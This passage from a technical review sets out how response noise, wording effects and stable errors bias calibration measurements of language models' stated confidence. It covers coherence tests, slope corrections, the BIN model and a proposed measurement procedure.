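Here *q* is the true probability, *b* is a bias shared by all questions, *c* is a stable error specific to one question, *w* is the effect of that question's wording, and *e* is the variation between runs of the same prompt. The underlying judgment, *t*, is *q* + *b* + *c*, and the response error is *w* + *e*.

A model that has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia will be too confident in that answer every time. Across many questions, such stable errors look like noise, but averaging repeated answers to the same question does not remove them.

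Stable errors can also be larger than the errors that repetition reveals. Suppose the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the errors have standard deviations of 0.10 for stable errors, 0.05 for wording and 0.03 for runs. Suppose also that the three kinds of error are independent of the true probabilities and of each other. A researcher who repeats one prompt finds an error of 0.03 and expects a calibration curve with a slope of 0.97. A researcher who also varies the wording finds an error of 0.058 and expects a slope of 0.91. The actual slope is 0.63, mostly because of the stable errors, which neither researcher could detect.

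Stable errors do not always flatten the curve. A calibrated judge with incomplete information also consistently guesses too low on some questions and too high on others, but its errors depend on the true probability. Outcomes are needed to distinguish these errors from ones that are independent of the true probability, because both kinds recur when a question is repeated.

### Running the same prompt again

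Some models' answers vary much more between runs than others'. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had three models predict the survey answers of 340 people, ten times each with the same prompt. For each of two survey items, it reports the share of the variance in single answers that came from differences between people rather than between runs. This share was 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.97 on both items for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 0.98 on both for Gemini 3 Flash. Averaging ten runs would raise the lowest share from 0.60 to 0.94. The models predicted survey answers rather than probabilities, so these figures cannot be applied to stated confidence.

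Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured stated confidence directly in eleven models, released mostly in 2024 and 2025. They sampled ten answers to each question. Among answers that meant the same thing, the standard deviation of confidence averaged less than 0.01 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and about 0.02 on PopQA, a set of factual questions. They then kept the question fixed and worded the instruction to answer it in ten different ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". The standard deviation was again only 0.01 to 0.02.

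Response error of that size explains almost none of these models' miscalibration. In the normal model with calibrated judgments, response error can produce an ECE of at most 0.8 times the error's standard deviation, or 1.6 percentage points here. The average ECE of stated confidence was 15 points on SciQ and 61 on PopQA.

However, stable confidence is not necessarily informative. The models' confidence in two sampled answers to the same question differed by only about 3 to 7 points more when the answers had different meanings than when they were equivalent. A model that states 90% confidence regardless of its answer is perfectly repeatable, but its confidence does not help distinguish one answer from another. Xia and colleagues show in a simulation that a score based only on the question's difficulty can have an ECE near zero.

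Kim and Kang likewise found little variation when they showed five open models their own answers and asked only for the probability. Stated confidence changed by at most 0.022 for any combination of model and question set. It did change when they wrote a correct answer differently, for instance by using another accepted name for the same thing.

### Changing the request for confidence

Xia and colleagues varied the instruction to answer. In a trivia experiment, Meyer and colleagues instead reworded the request for confidence, which had a larger effect.

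*Look It Up* (2025) compared two ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for their confidence on 100 questions. One prompt asked the model to rate its confidence between 0 and 1, and the other asked it to accompany its answer with a confidence score between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with or without web search. If both wordings produce independent errors of equal size, this correlation is an estimate of the reliability ratio. Response error would then make up 12% to 16% of the variance, and perfectly calibrated judgments would give a curve with a slope of about 0.86.

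*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports a correlation of only 0.126 between two request formats, far below the 0.60 the researchers had set in advance as the minimum for a stable trait. A reliability ratio of 0.126 would mean an almost flat curve. This result doesn't contradict the one for GPT-5 and Claude, because the models included small ones with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and the formats differed by more than a few words. It does mean that no single reliability figure applies to all language models.

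A correlation is also unaffected by any shift that is the same for all questions. If a new wording raised every stated confidence by 10 points, the correlation would be 1 but the overconfidence score would rise by 10 points. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) checked for such shifts in five models whose mean stated confidence was 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. When a differently phrased question asked for a percentage, every model remained overconfident and four of the five shifted by less than 10 points, so the wording of one prompt doesn't explain overconfidence of this size.

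The response scale can matter more than the wording. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave four models problems in which Bayes' theorem determines the correct probability. Using a scale from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15 instead of 0 to 100 increased the average absolute error by about 7 points for problems stated in percentages and by 8 to 12 points for problems stated in frequencies. Rounding to whole numbers would account for only about 2 points. The rest could be scatter or a consistent mistake in converting between scales, because the average absolute error does not distinguish between them.

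### Potash's split between noise and inconsistency

Potash designed his test to make that separation. The test uses the law of total probability, under which an event's probability equals the average of its probabilities under each possible circumstance, weighted by how likely each circumstance is.

One of his problems concerns a textile plant that may close. Several newspapers have reported on the closure, and the model has to judge from their past record whether one of them, the *Gazette*, is careful or careless. The correct probability that the *Gazette* is careful is 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability of closure is

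$$0.258\times0.114+0.742\times0.374=0.307.$$

Potash asks the model for the overall probability and for each part in separate calls, so that no answer can influence another. He then combines the model's probabilities for the parts in the same way and subtracts the log-odds of the result from the log-odds of the direct answer to get the residual. If a model's parts combined to 0.307 but its direct answer was 0.36, the residual would be +0.24.

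A residual can arise because the answers vary at random or because the model's judgments really do disagree with each other. Potash therefore asked some of the problems in three wordings, beginning "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that". This gave him three residuals for each of 83 comparisons, and he split their variance in three steps:

1. For each comparison, he calculated the variance of the three residuals around their own mean. The average over all comparisons, σ², is the wording noise.
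2. He averaged the three residuals for each comparison, squared the result and took the mean over all comparisons.
3. He subtracted σ²/3, because an average of three independent errors still has a third of the variance of one. What remains estimates the mean square of the true residuals, and its square root is the persistent residual.

Without the last step, even a perfectly consistent model would appear inconsistent, because its three errors would rarely cancel exactly. The table gives results in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a probability of one half.

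| Model | Mean residual | Wording noise | Persistent residual (95% interval) | Persistent share of variance | Mean error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.13) | 20% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.14) | 0% | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.40) | 44% | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.21 (0.00 to 0.32) | 14% | 0.47 |
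| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.28 (0.10 to 0.40) | 24% | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.11 (0.00 to 0.25) | 4% | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.35 (0.15 to 0.48) | 23% | 0.50 |

The mean residual averages the absolute sizes of the residuals over 90 comparisons in one wording, while the noise and the persistent residual are root-mean-square figures, which give large values more weight. DeepSeek's persistent residual can therefore exceed its mean residual, since the model was almost exactly consistent on most problems and far off on a few.

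GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have the same mean residual, but the last step gives them very different persistent residuals. The published figures imply that the mean square in the second step was about 0.106 for GLM and 0.162 for Gemini. Subtracting a third of the wording variance removes 0.094 from GLM's figure and 0.083 from Gemini's, leaving 0.012 and 0.078, the squares of the persistent residuals in the table. But each estimate is a difference between two uncertain numbers, and the intervals overlap, so the contrast between the two models is only suggestive.

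The "wording noise" also includes variation between runs. Potash ran each wording only once, so the answers could have changed even if the wording had stayed the same. The noise is also measured in a residual, which depends on at least five separate answers, rather than in one stated probability. If the direct answer and the combined parts contribute equally and independently to this noise, the error in a direct answer would have a standard deviation of about 0.37 in log-odds for GLM, or 9 percentage points near a probability of 50%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it would be about 3 points.

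Noise also depends on the kind of question. When problems stated every probability, so that the model only had to calculate, Claude Opus 5.5 had a wording noise of 0.07. When problems used phrases such as "usually" or "most sources are careful", its noise rose to 0.43. Six of the seven models, all but Grok, were noisier on the verbal problems. A noise estimate from one test may therefore be badly wrong for another.

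### Why consistency is not calibration

Potash's residual measures coherence, meaning whether a model's probabilities agree with each other, and not calibration, which requires comparing them with outcomes. In a problem with two possible circumstances, a model that answered 0.5 to every question would have a residual of zero, because its parts would also combine to 0.5, even though its answers would carry no information about the outcomes.

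Potash constructed the problems, so he could also compare the direct answers with the correct probabilities. Opus had no detectable persistent residual, but its answers were off by 0.38 in log-odds on average. A small persistent residual does not rule out large stable errors, because errors that affect the direct answer and the parts in the same way cancel in the residual.

On verbal problems, the error against the truth depends partly on what number the model attaches to "usually", so not all of it can be attributed to the model. Averaged over the seven models, the error in the direct answer was 0.09 on problems that stated every probability and 0.69 on verbal problems.

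Incoherence is still a useful warning sign of error, and a researcher can calculate the residual without knowing any correct answers. Within each model, answers with larger residuals tended to be further from the truth, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because if two estimates of the same quantity disagree, at least one must be wrong.

### Combinations in which random error cancels

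Costello and Watts's test, which is based on their memory model, can also detect random error when the true probabilities are unknown. In that model, a person misreads each remembered episode with probability *d*, so a true probability *P* produces an average estimate of *d* + (1 − 2*d*)*P*. The first *d* is the same for every event. These constant terms cancel in a combination that adds as many estimates as it subtracts, and one *d* remains if the combination adds one more estimate than it subtracts.

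Suppose *d* is 0.1, event A has probability 0.6, event B has 0.5, and both occur together with probability 0.3. The probability that at least one occurs is then 0.8. The average estimates of these four numbers are 0.58, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.74. In the balanced combination P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), the errors cancel:

$$0.58+0.50-0.34-0.74=0.$$

Probability theory also requires that P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) equal zero. The true value of P(B and not A) is 0.2, but its average estimate is 0.26. With average estimates, the sum is therefore 0.58 + 0.26 − 0.74 = 0.10, which equals *d*. Combinations with two more plus signs than minus signs should give 2*d*.

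In their second experiment, 66 students estimated such probabilities for the weather in Ireland. The results for combinations with one and two extra plus signs were close to the predicted ratio of one to two. The balanced combinations had an overall mean of −0.01 on a 100-point scale, but they fit the prediction less well than this suggests, because the figure pools two combinations with means of −3.90 and +3.82. If the 594 values for each combination were independent, both means would be more than three standard errors from zero. The evidence is weaker than that because the values came from only 66 people, but the cancellation may not have been complete.

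Random error can also create logical violations in single answers. If A almost always occurs together with B, the estimates for "A" and "A and B" should be nearly equal, and chance will put "A and B" higher up to half the time. Students made this error, called the conjunction fallacy, in 46% of cases, and those with a higher estimated *d* made it more often. Counting violations is therefore a poor way to separate noise from faulty reasoning. This caution also applies to a 2026 study by Imannezhad and colleagues, cited by Jhang, in which GPT-5's judgments broke the rules 18.8% of the time and people's judgments 58.5%.

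Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 on eight combinations of probabilities that should each equal zero. They asked about 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England and half about politics, such as Greece leaving the EU. As in people, the deviation from zero depended on how many terms were added and how many were subtracted. Larger models deviated less, but none was fully coherent.

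They also sent each prompt five times at temperature 1. The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, as people's do. The limits of the scale would tend to produce this pattern whatever caused the variation, because answers that average 0.98 have little room to vary. A version of Costello and Watts's model in which the person reads only a sample of episodes also predicts the pattern. The original version does not, because its variance is the same at every probability.

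The pattern in the averages does not prove that noise caused it. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would also score zero on the balanced combinations, and would score 0.5 and 1 on those with one and two extra plus signs. Zhu and Griffiths prefer an explanation called the Bayesian Sampler, in which a judge draws *N* samples in mind and combines them with a prior expectation worth β successes and β failures. The average estimate is

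$$E[s]=\frac{N P+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

When *d* = β/(*N* + 2β), this formula is the same as Costello and Watts's. With eight samples and a β of 1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82, the same result as misreading a tenth of all episodes. No combination of average estimates can distinguish the two accounts, although Costello and Watts's describes a faulty memory and the other describes a sensible adjustment for limited evidence. Zhu and Griffiths argue that training a model to predict the next word resembles Bayesian inference, but they acknowledge that their data fit both accounts.

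Either process would pull stated probabilities toward 0.5. On its own, this pull makes a calibration curve steeper than the diagonal, with a slope of 1.25 when *d* is 0.1. Scatter in the reports makes the curve flatter, so the net effect depends on which is larger. The pull toward 0.5 cannot explain why a model outputs 95% on questions it usually gets wrong.

### Whether averaging several estimates helps

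If a researcher uses *W* wordings and runs each one *R* times, the average has an error variance of

$$\sigma_c^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{WR},$$

apart from any shared bias. The subscripts refer to stable errors, wording and runs. With the standard deviations in the first example, a single answer has a typical error of 0.116. Ten runs of one wording reduce it only to 0.112, while ten wordings run once each reduce it to 0.102. Under these assumptions, new wordings are never worse than repeats of the same prompt, because they average out both kinds of response error. But no number of calls brings the error below 0.10.

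Potash's figures suggest that averaging ten wordings would cut the typical residual from 0.54 to 0.20 for GLM and from 0.57 to 0.32 for Gemini. The variance between wordings can also be used to correct a calibration curve without averaging.

Asking for several estimates in a single reply takes less compute than asking for each one separately, but the estimates are not independent, because the model conditions each one on the earlier ones. Jhang compared this method with a direct question in four models.

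| Request | Average error on Bayesian problems | Average error on framing problems |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 points | 7.89 points |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.76 points | 0.00 points |
| Five estimates | 7.75 points | 0.08 points |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 points | 2.13 points |

In the framing problems, the model estimates the overall success rate of two groups described by either their successes or their failures. Averaging five estimates nearly eliminated the error on these problems but increased it on the Bayesian problems. Asking for weights added error because it changed the estimates themselves. Once a model had written five weighted estimates, using or ignoring the weights changed the result by only about 0.05 points. Working through the arithmetic first helped far more than averaging with or without weights, which suggests that most of the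 original error was in the model's judgment and not in how it reported that judgment.

Asking a model for several estimates in one reply can also make its answers less extreme without making them less noisy. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a short description of a scene and asked how likely a statement about it was, before and after adding a sentence that made the statement more or less plausible. When Qwen3-8B gave a single estimate, 29.6% of its answers were at most 5% or at least 95%, compared with 4.3% when the answer was the weighted average of five estimates. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the share fell from 25.2% to 14.4%.

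The averages also responded less to the evidence. On average, the new sentence moved Qwen3-8B's single estimate 18.6 points in the right direction, but its weighted average only 10.7. GPT-6.1 Sol's single estimate moved 25.3 points and its weighted average 22.8. In Qwen3-8B, the estimate with the highest weight moved about 14 points, so some of the reduction came from asking for five estimates and some from averaging them. Fewer extreme answers would probably lower the ECE of an overconfident model, but if its confidence also follows the evidence less closely, it may become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

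Combining different kinds of confidence has not proved a general solution either. Meyer and colleagues tried a fixed average of stated confidence and agreement between repeated answers, and found that it did not transfer reliably between models.

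## Correcting calibration results with error models

A researcher can use an error model to infer the underlying judgments from stated confidence. The four methods in this table need different data, and their definitions of "error" are not all the same.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope correction | Confidence, marks and a reliability ratio | Errors average zero and are independent of the judgments | Calibration slope of the underlying judgments |
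| Comparison with a calibrated judge | Confidence, marks and an error variance | The benchmark judge has random error but no bias | Overconfidence beyond what error would produce |
| Fitted response-error model | Confidence and marks | Underlying judgments are calibrated | The error variance that best fits the data |
| Bias, information and noise (BIN) model | Forecasts and outcomes for many events | Forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise | The size of each component and its effect on the Brier score |

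### Correcting a slope

Response error multiplies the slope of the calibration curve by the reliability ratio, so dividing the observed slope by that ratio recovers the slope for the underlying judgments. Statisticians call this regression with error in the predictor. If the observed slope is 0.6 and the ratio is 0.8, the underlying slope is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. Noise then accounts for 0.15 of the 0.40 gap between the observed slope and the ideal value of 1, and the underlying judgments account for the other 0.25.

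The answer depends heavily on the ratio:

| Reliability ratio | Underlying slope | Shortfall due to noise | Shortfall that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0 |

With a ratio of 0.5, the underlying slope would be 1.2, which means that the underlying judgments are not extreme enough.

The ratio must match the way the study measured confidence. If a single reply has a ratio of 0.8, the average of three replies with independent errors has a ratio of 0.92. A slope of 0.6 for those averages would imply an underlying slope of 0.65, whereas dividing by the single-reply ratio would wrongly give 0.75.

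Both the slope and the ratio are estimates. If each has a standard error of 0.05, the corrected slope of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.08 and a 95% interval from roughly 0.60 to 0.90. The interval excludes 1, so noise would be unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

Noise can explain a larger share of the ECE than of the slope's shortfall below 1, because it also spreads the stated values further from their mean. If stated confidence has a standard deviation of 0.15 and its average equals overall accuracy, a slope of 0.6 gives an ECE of 4.8 percentage points in the normal model. With a reliability ratio of 0.8, the underlying judgments would have an ECE of 2.7 points, so noise accounts for 44% of the ECE and 38% of the slope's shortfall.

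A researcher with two reports for every answer can skip the separate estimate of the ratio. If *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the two reports and *y* is the mark, the underlying slope is

$$b=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(y,s_2)}{\operatorname{Cov}(s_1,s_2)}.$$

When the errors in the two reports are independent, neither covariance contains error variance. If the covariances are 0.0135 and 0.018, the slope is their ratio, 0.75. Both reports must be about the same answer. If the model answers the question again for each report, its confidence may change because its answer has changed.

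### Comparing results with a noisy but calibrated judge

The 1997 test by Budescu, Wallsten and Au checks whether confidence is too high on average, which the slope correction does not do. Its benchmark is a calibrated judge with random response error, and it draws partly on an earlier model of how people turn uncertain beliefs into stated probabilities.

Such a benchmark needs an error variance, which can be estimated from repeated reports on the same question without using the marks. If the errors are independent, the variance is estimated by half the average squared difference between two reports. For example, if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.14, the error in one report has a standard deviation of 0.10.

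In the earlier example with errors of that size, the calibrated judge was right on 89% of answers with a stated confidence of 0.95. If real answers at that level were right only 80% of the time, random error would account for 6 of the 15 points of overconfidence and leave 9 unexplained. A result that matched the 89% benchmark would be less conclusive, because a small study can easily miss a moderate bias.

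### How large the error is in people

Juslin and colleagues estimated the error variance without repeating any questions. Their full model of human confidence has four adjustable quantities:

- how often people infer an answer instead of remembering it
- how well the clues they use predict the right answer
- how much experience they have with those clues
- the variance of their response error

For their review, they left out the first quantity and assumed that people knew exactly how reliable each clue was. They set the second so that the model got 73% of questions right, as the participants had. They then chose the error variance that best fit the calibration curve and the distribution of responses, which together gave 12 data points.

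The best-fitting variance was 0.02 (a standard deviation of 0.14), close to earlier estimates of 0.02 and 0.017. If this estimate is right, then except near the ends of the scale, the difference between two reports by the same person on the same question should have a standard deviation of about 0.20. Asking people the same questions twice would test this directly.

Researchers cannot use the human estimate of error variance, 0.02, to correct a language model's results. When Xia and colleagues reworded the instruction to answer, the standard deviation of stated confidence was at most about 0.02, so the variance was at most about 0.0004, one-fiftieth of the human estimate. If a model's stated confidence had a variance of 0.0225 across questions, an error variance of 0.02 would imply a reliability ratio of 0.11 and raise an observed slope of 0.6 to 5.4. An error variance of 0.0004 would raise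 the slope only to 0.61.

Some evidence for response error in people does not depend on how well the model fits a calibration curve. *Brunswikian and Thurstonian Origins of Bias in Probability Assessment* (Juslin, Olsson and Björkman, 1997) showed that response error should cause more overconfidence on a full-range scale than on a half-range one. On a half-range scale, people choose an answer and state their confidence in it from 50% to 100%. On a full-range scale, they state the probability, from 0% to 100%, that a statement is true.

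A person with no idea of the answer is right 50% of the time on either scale, but an error variance of 0.02 raises their average confidence above that. On the half-range scale, the average is about 56%, because errors that would take the report below 50% leave it at 50%. On the full-range scale, it is about 61%, because a report of 40% means 60% confidence that the statement is false, so errors in both directions add confidence.

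Juslin, Olsson and Björkman illustrated the difference with real data. A person who exaggerated in the same way on both scales but made no random errors would not show this difference. The comparison is good evidence that people make random errors, but it does not show that the variance is as large as 0.02.

### Why a good fit does not rule out bias

If a researcher chooses the error variance to fit the calibration curve, noise can explain almost any flat curve. In the normal model with calibrated judgments, the best-fitting reliability ratio equals the observed slope. If the observed slope is 0.6, the ratio is also 0.6, and dividing the slope by the ratio gives a corrected slope of 1, as it would for any other observed slope. The researcher has assumed that the judgments are unbiased, so the fit cannot be evidence that they are.

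Merkle, Sieck and Van Zandt raised this problem in 2008. According to Merkle's later summary, they showed that the error term can mimic several systematic biases, including the tendency to give too little weight to the alternative answer. The variance that Juslin and colleagues estimated therefore probably includes bias as well as random error. Merkle notes that the model accounts for 99% of the variance in their data, even though people "obviously do not respond according to the model".

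Random error can be completely confused with exaggeration, as two hypothetical judges show. The first has calibrated judgments but adds random error to them. The second makes no random errors but states confidences 1.44 times as far from 0.75 as they should be.

| | Noisy judge | Exaggerating judge |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the chance of being right | 0.15 | 0.125 |
| Standard deviation of random error | 0.10 | 0 |
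| Standard deviation of stated confidence | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Calibration slope | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Correlation between two reports | 0.69 | 1.00 |

If all the distributions are normal, a judge who consistently exaggerates and a judge whose stated confidence contains random error can produce the same calibration curve and the same spread of stated confidence. If each judge answers each question only once, adding more questions will not distinguish them. Asking each question twice would, because only the exaggerating judge would consistently repeat the same number. The error variance therefore has to be estimated from data, such as repeated answers, that do not already contain the pattern it is meant to explain.

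Olsson, Juslin and Winman (2008) replied in *The role of random error in confidence judgment*. According to Merkle, both sides discussed the surprisingly large estimated variance and defined "response error" differently.

Much of the dispute depends on that definition. If response error covers only slips in turning a settled belief into a number, a standard deviation of 0.14 is hard to believe, and bias probably accounts for part of it. A large value is less surprising if the term also covers changes in the belief itself and differences in how people use the scale. Juslin and colleagues had mentioned differences between people as a possible source in their 2000 paper. Under this broader definition, however, a large error variance is weaker evidence that individual people are unbiased, because someone who always overstates their confidence by 10 points is biased even if someone else always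 understates theirs by the same amount.

Pooling people's answers makes random error harder to separate from bias. In *Hierarchical models of simple mechanisms underlying confidence in decision making*, Merkle, Smithson and Verkuilen observe that support for simple error and bias models has typically come from data averaged over people, which can destroy important detail. Pooling answers from several language models would cause the same problem, because stable differences between the models would look like random error.

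Some later models of human confidence include both noise and bias. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* presents one that allows for both at two stages, when people assess their evidence and when they report their confidence. Adding a bias term solves the problem only if the data make it possible to tell bias from noise.

### Bias, information and noise in forecasts

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) offers a model that estimates all three components from forecasts and their outcomes. It explains them with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster gives the probability of two heads. A forecaster who sees neither toss should say 0.25, while one who sees only the first should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. The second forecaster's answers vary, but this variation is information because it is correlated with the outcome.

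Suppose the task is to forecast whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. A biased forecaster might believe that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and forecast 0.36 before any toss. A noisy forecaster might see the first toss and an unrelated one, mistake them for the two that count, and forecast 1 if both are heads and 0 otherwise. The noisy forecaster's forecasts would average 0.25, as they should, but their variance would be 0.1875. Of that variance, 0.0625 is information, which equals the forecasts' covariance with the outcome, and the other 0.125 is noise.

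The full model applies this idea to a hidden scale. An event happens if a normally distributed quantity *Z*\*, with a variance of 1, is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another normal quantity, *Z*. The components are

$$\text{bias}=E[Z]-E[Z^*],\quad \gamma=\operatorname{Cov}(Z,Z^*),\quad \delta=\operatorname{Var}(Z)-\gamma,$$

where γ is information and δ is noise. The forecast is Φ(*Z*/√(1 − γ)), where Φ converts a value on the normal scale into a probability.

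This formula assumes that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who knew about them would correct for them, and their forecasts would then look exactly like those of unbiased, noise-free forecasters with less information. No one could distinguish the two cases from the data alone, so the model's estimates depend on this assumption.

BIN's "noise" is also broader than response error. It includes any variation unrelated to the outcome, so it can include mistakes that a forecaster would repeat every time, even consistent exaggeration. For example, a forecaster of events that happen half the time might have an information value of 0.30 and no noise, but say 93% when 84% would be right and 77% when 69% would be right. Solving the BIN equations for these forecasts gives an information value of 0.41 and a noise value of 0.15. BIN therefore has the problem that Merkle,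 Sieck and Van Zandt identified, despite its separate bias term, which measures whether forecasts are too high or too low on average, not whether they are too extreme.

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community. They studied training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the best forecasters together, and found that all three improved forecasts mainly by reducing noise. The model needs a fair amount of data. With 100 simulated questions and about 75 forecasters in each group, its typical error in estimating a component was always below 0.14 and usually well below 0.05.

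In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied BIN to a language model. They trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B to forecast news events, each with a different scoring rule as its reward, then sampled five forecasts from each version for each of 965 new questions. Lower bias contributed the most to every version's improvement, reducing the Brier score by 3.7% to 6.6% of the original model's score as estimated by BIN. The effect of changes in noise ranged from worsening the score by 1.6% to improving it by 2.6%. Unlike the people in the tournament, the language model improved mainly because its average forecasts came closer to how often events happened.

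The repeated forecasts also allow a test of response error without BIN. If the errors are independent and normal, taking the median of five forecasts removes about 70% of the error variance. For the untrained model, using medians lowered the Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179 but the ECE only from 0.110 to 0.107. Variation between runs therefore explains very little of the model's calibration error. All five runs used the same prompt, so the test cannot detect errors caused by the prompt's wording.

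In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. But if much of a group's "noise" in the BIN sense consists of errors its members share, averaging will help less than the noise estimate suggests.

### Errors that are bounded, skewed or shared

Slope corrections assume that errors average to zero, have the same variance at every level of confidence, and are independent between reports. Language models can violate each of these assumptions.

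Stated confidence cannot exceed 100%, which makes errors look smaller near the top of the scale. If a model's underlying judgment is 98% and its error would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points without the limit, its reports have a standard deviation of only 6.5 points. A model that always states 100% would appear perfectly reliable, even if its internal assessment of the answer varied.

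Converting confidence to log-odds removes the upper limit, but 100% has infinite log-odds, so researchers have to replace it with a lower number. Potash used 0.99, with log-odds of 4.6, and the tournament study used 0.9999, which would have log-odds of 9.2. The choice can change the error variance and the slope for a model whose stated confidence is often 100%. In Potash's study, between 6.6% and 9.6% of each model's answers were at or beyond his limits, and he checked that other limits led to the same conclusions.

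Skewed errors bend the calibration curve. Suppose the underlying judgments are calibrated, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The stated confidence is 0.03 above the judgment in 90% of replies and 0.27 below it in the other 10%. The errors average zero, and the reliability ratio is 0.74.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy predicted from the ratio | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 90% | 92% |
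| 0.40 | 49% | 58% |

The ratio still gives the correct slope for the best-fitting straight line, but it is unreliable at individual confidence levels. Many answers stated at 0.40 came from an underlying judgment of 0.67 that happened to be shifted by the large error.

Errors that affect all questions at once do not average out as a study adds questions. If each wording of a prompt shifts all of a model's stated confidences by the same amount, and these shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, they give a study with three wordings a standard error of 2.9 points in mean confidence, whether it asks 100 or 100,000 questions. These shifts do not show up in the reliability ratio.

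Errors that recur in every report on a question count as part of the underlying judgment, so the correction rightly leaves them in.

### A procedure for language models

A study of a language model can avoid most of these problems if the researcher plans the repeated measurements in advance.

1. **Choose the questions.** Draw them at random from a defined population, before testing any model on them. Split them into two halves, keeping all replies to a question in the same half, and use one half to develop any correction and the other to test it. Where possible, add questions whose true probabilities are known.

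2. **Fix the answers.** Record one answer to each question. In separate calls, ask for the probability that this answer is correct. Use at least five wordings that mean the same thing, and run each at least three times with the settings that users would have.

3. **Separate the sources of variation.** First subtract each wording's average shift across all questions, and report those shifts. For each question, calculate the variance between runs of the same wording and the variance between the wordings' averages. The second figure still contains some variation between runs, so subtract the run variance divided by the number of runs.

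4. **Audit the marks.** Have people check a random sample of answers at each level of confidence, without seeing the confidence or the automated mark. Have two people mark some of the answers independently, and ask an expert to settle disagreements. Use the results to estimate the automated grader's error rates and correct the accuracies.

5. **Simulate a calibrated model.** Give the simulated model underlying judgments with the estimated spread, and make each answer right with a probability equal to its judgment. Add response error, rounding and grading errors of the measured size. Analyse the simulated data with the same bins as the real data, and repeat this about 1,000 times.

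6. **Compare the results on the held-out questions.** Report the overconfidence score, slope and ECE for the real model, next to the range of each in the simulations. To calculate intervals for the real model, resample whole questions, because replies to the same question are not independent.

*Recursive State-Augmented Language Models* (2026) shows the value of known probabilities by comparing a stochastic and a deterministic version of a language model. With 512 right-or-wrong labels, the ECE was 0.063 for the stochastic version and 0.048 for the deterministic one, a difference too uncertain to favour either. When measured against the exact probabilities, the stochastic version had a clearly lower calibration error, at 0.035 compared with 0.081.

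The third step might give a variance of 0.0009 between runs and 0.0027 between the averages of three runs in each wording. Subtracting a third of the run variance from 0.0027 leaves 0.0024 for wording. Adding the run and wording variances gives a single report an error variance of 0.0033. If stated confidence has a total variance of 0.0225, the reliability ratio is 0.85. Dividing an observed slope of 0.6 by this ratio gives 0.70, so noise explains 0.10 of the 0.40 shortfall from a slope of 1.

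For the simulation, the researcher can start from each question's average stated confidence. These averages still contain some error, which makes them slightly too spread out. To correct this, the researcher can multiply each average's distance from the overall mean by the square root of the averages' reliability ratio. In the example, averages over five wordings and three runs have a ratio of 0.97, so the distances shrink by about 1%.

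The researcher can draw the simulated errors from the observed differences between replies to questions with similar average confidence, rather than from a normal distribution. This preserves much of the skew and the smaller variation near 100%. If a wording causes a shift on all questions, that shift should affect all the simulated answers together.

Noise adds less to ECE when the real gaps between confidence and accuracy are large. So if the real model's ECE is 0.11 and the simulations average 0.04, the difference of 0.07 does not measure the miscalibration of the underlying judgments. A better estimate comes from rerunning the simulation with different degrees of miscalibration until it reproduces the overconfidence score and calibration curve of the real data.

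## Which findings about language models remain

### Average overconfidence

Michael and colleagues found that eleven models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. Response error that averages zero could have widened this gap only by changing which answer the researchers scored. The table gives the eleven models' averages for each question set.

| Question set | Questions | Stated confidence | Share correct | Gap |
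|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 points |
| HaluEval, with answers supplied | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 points |
| BoolQ, true-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| LifeEval | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 points |
| SciQ, science questions | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
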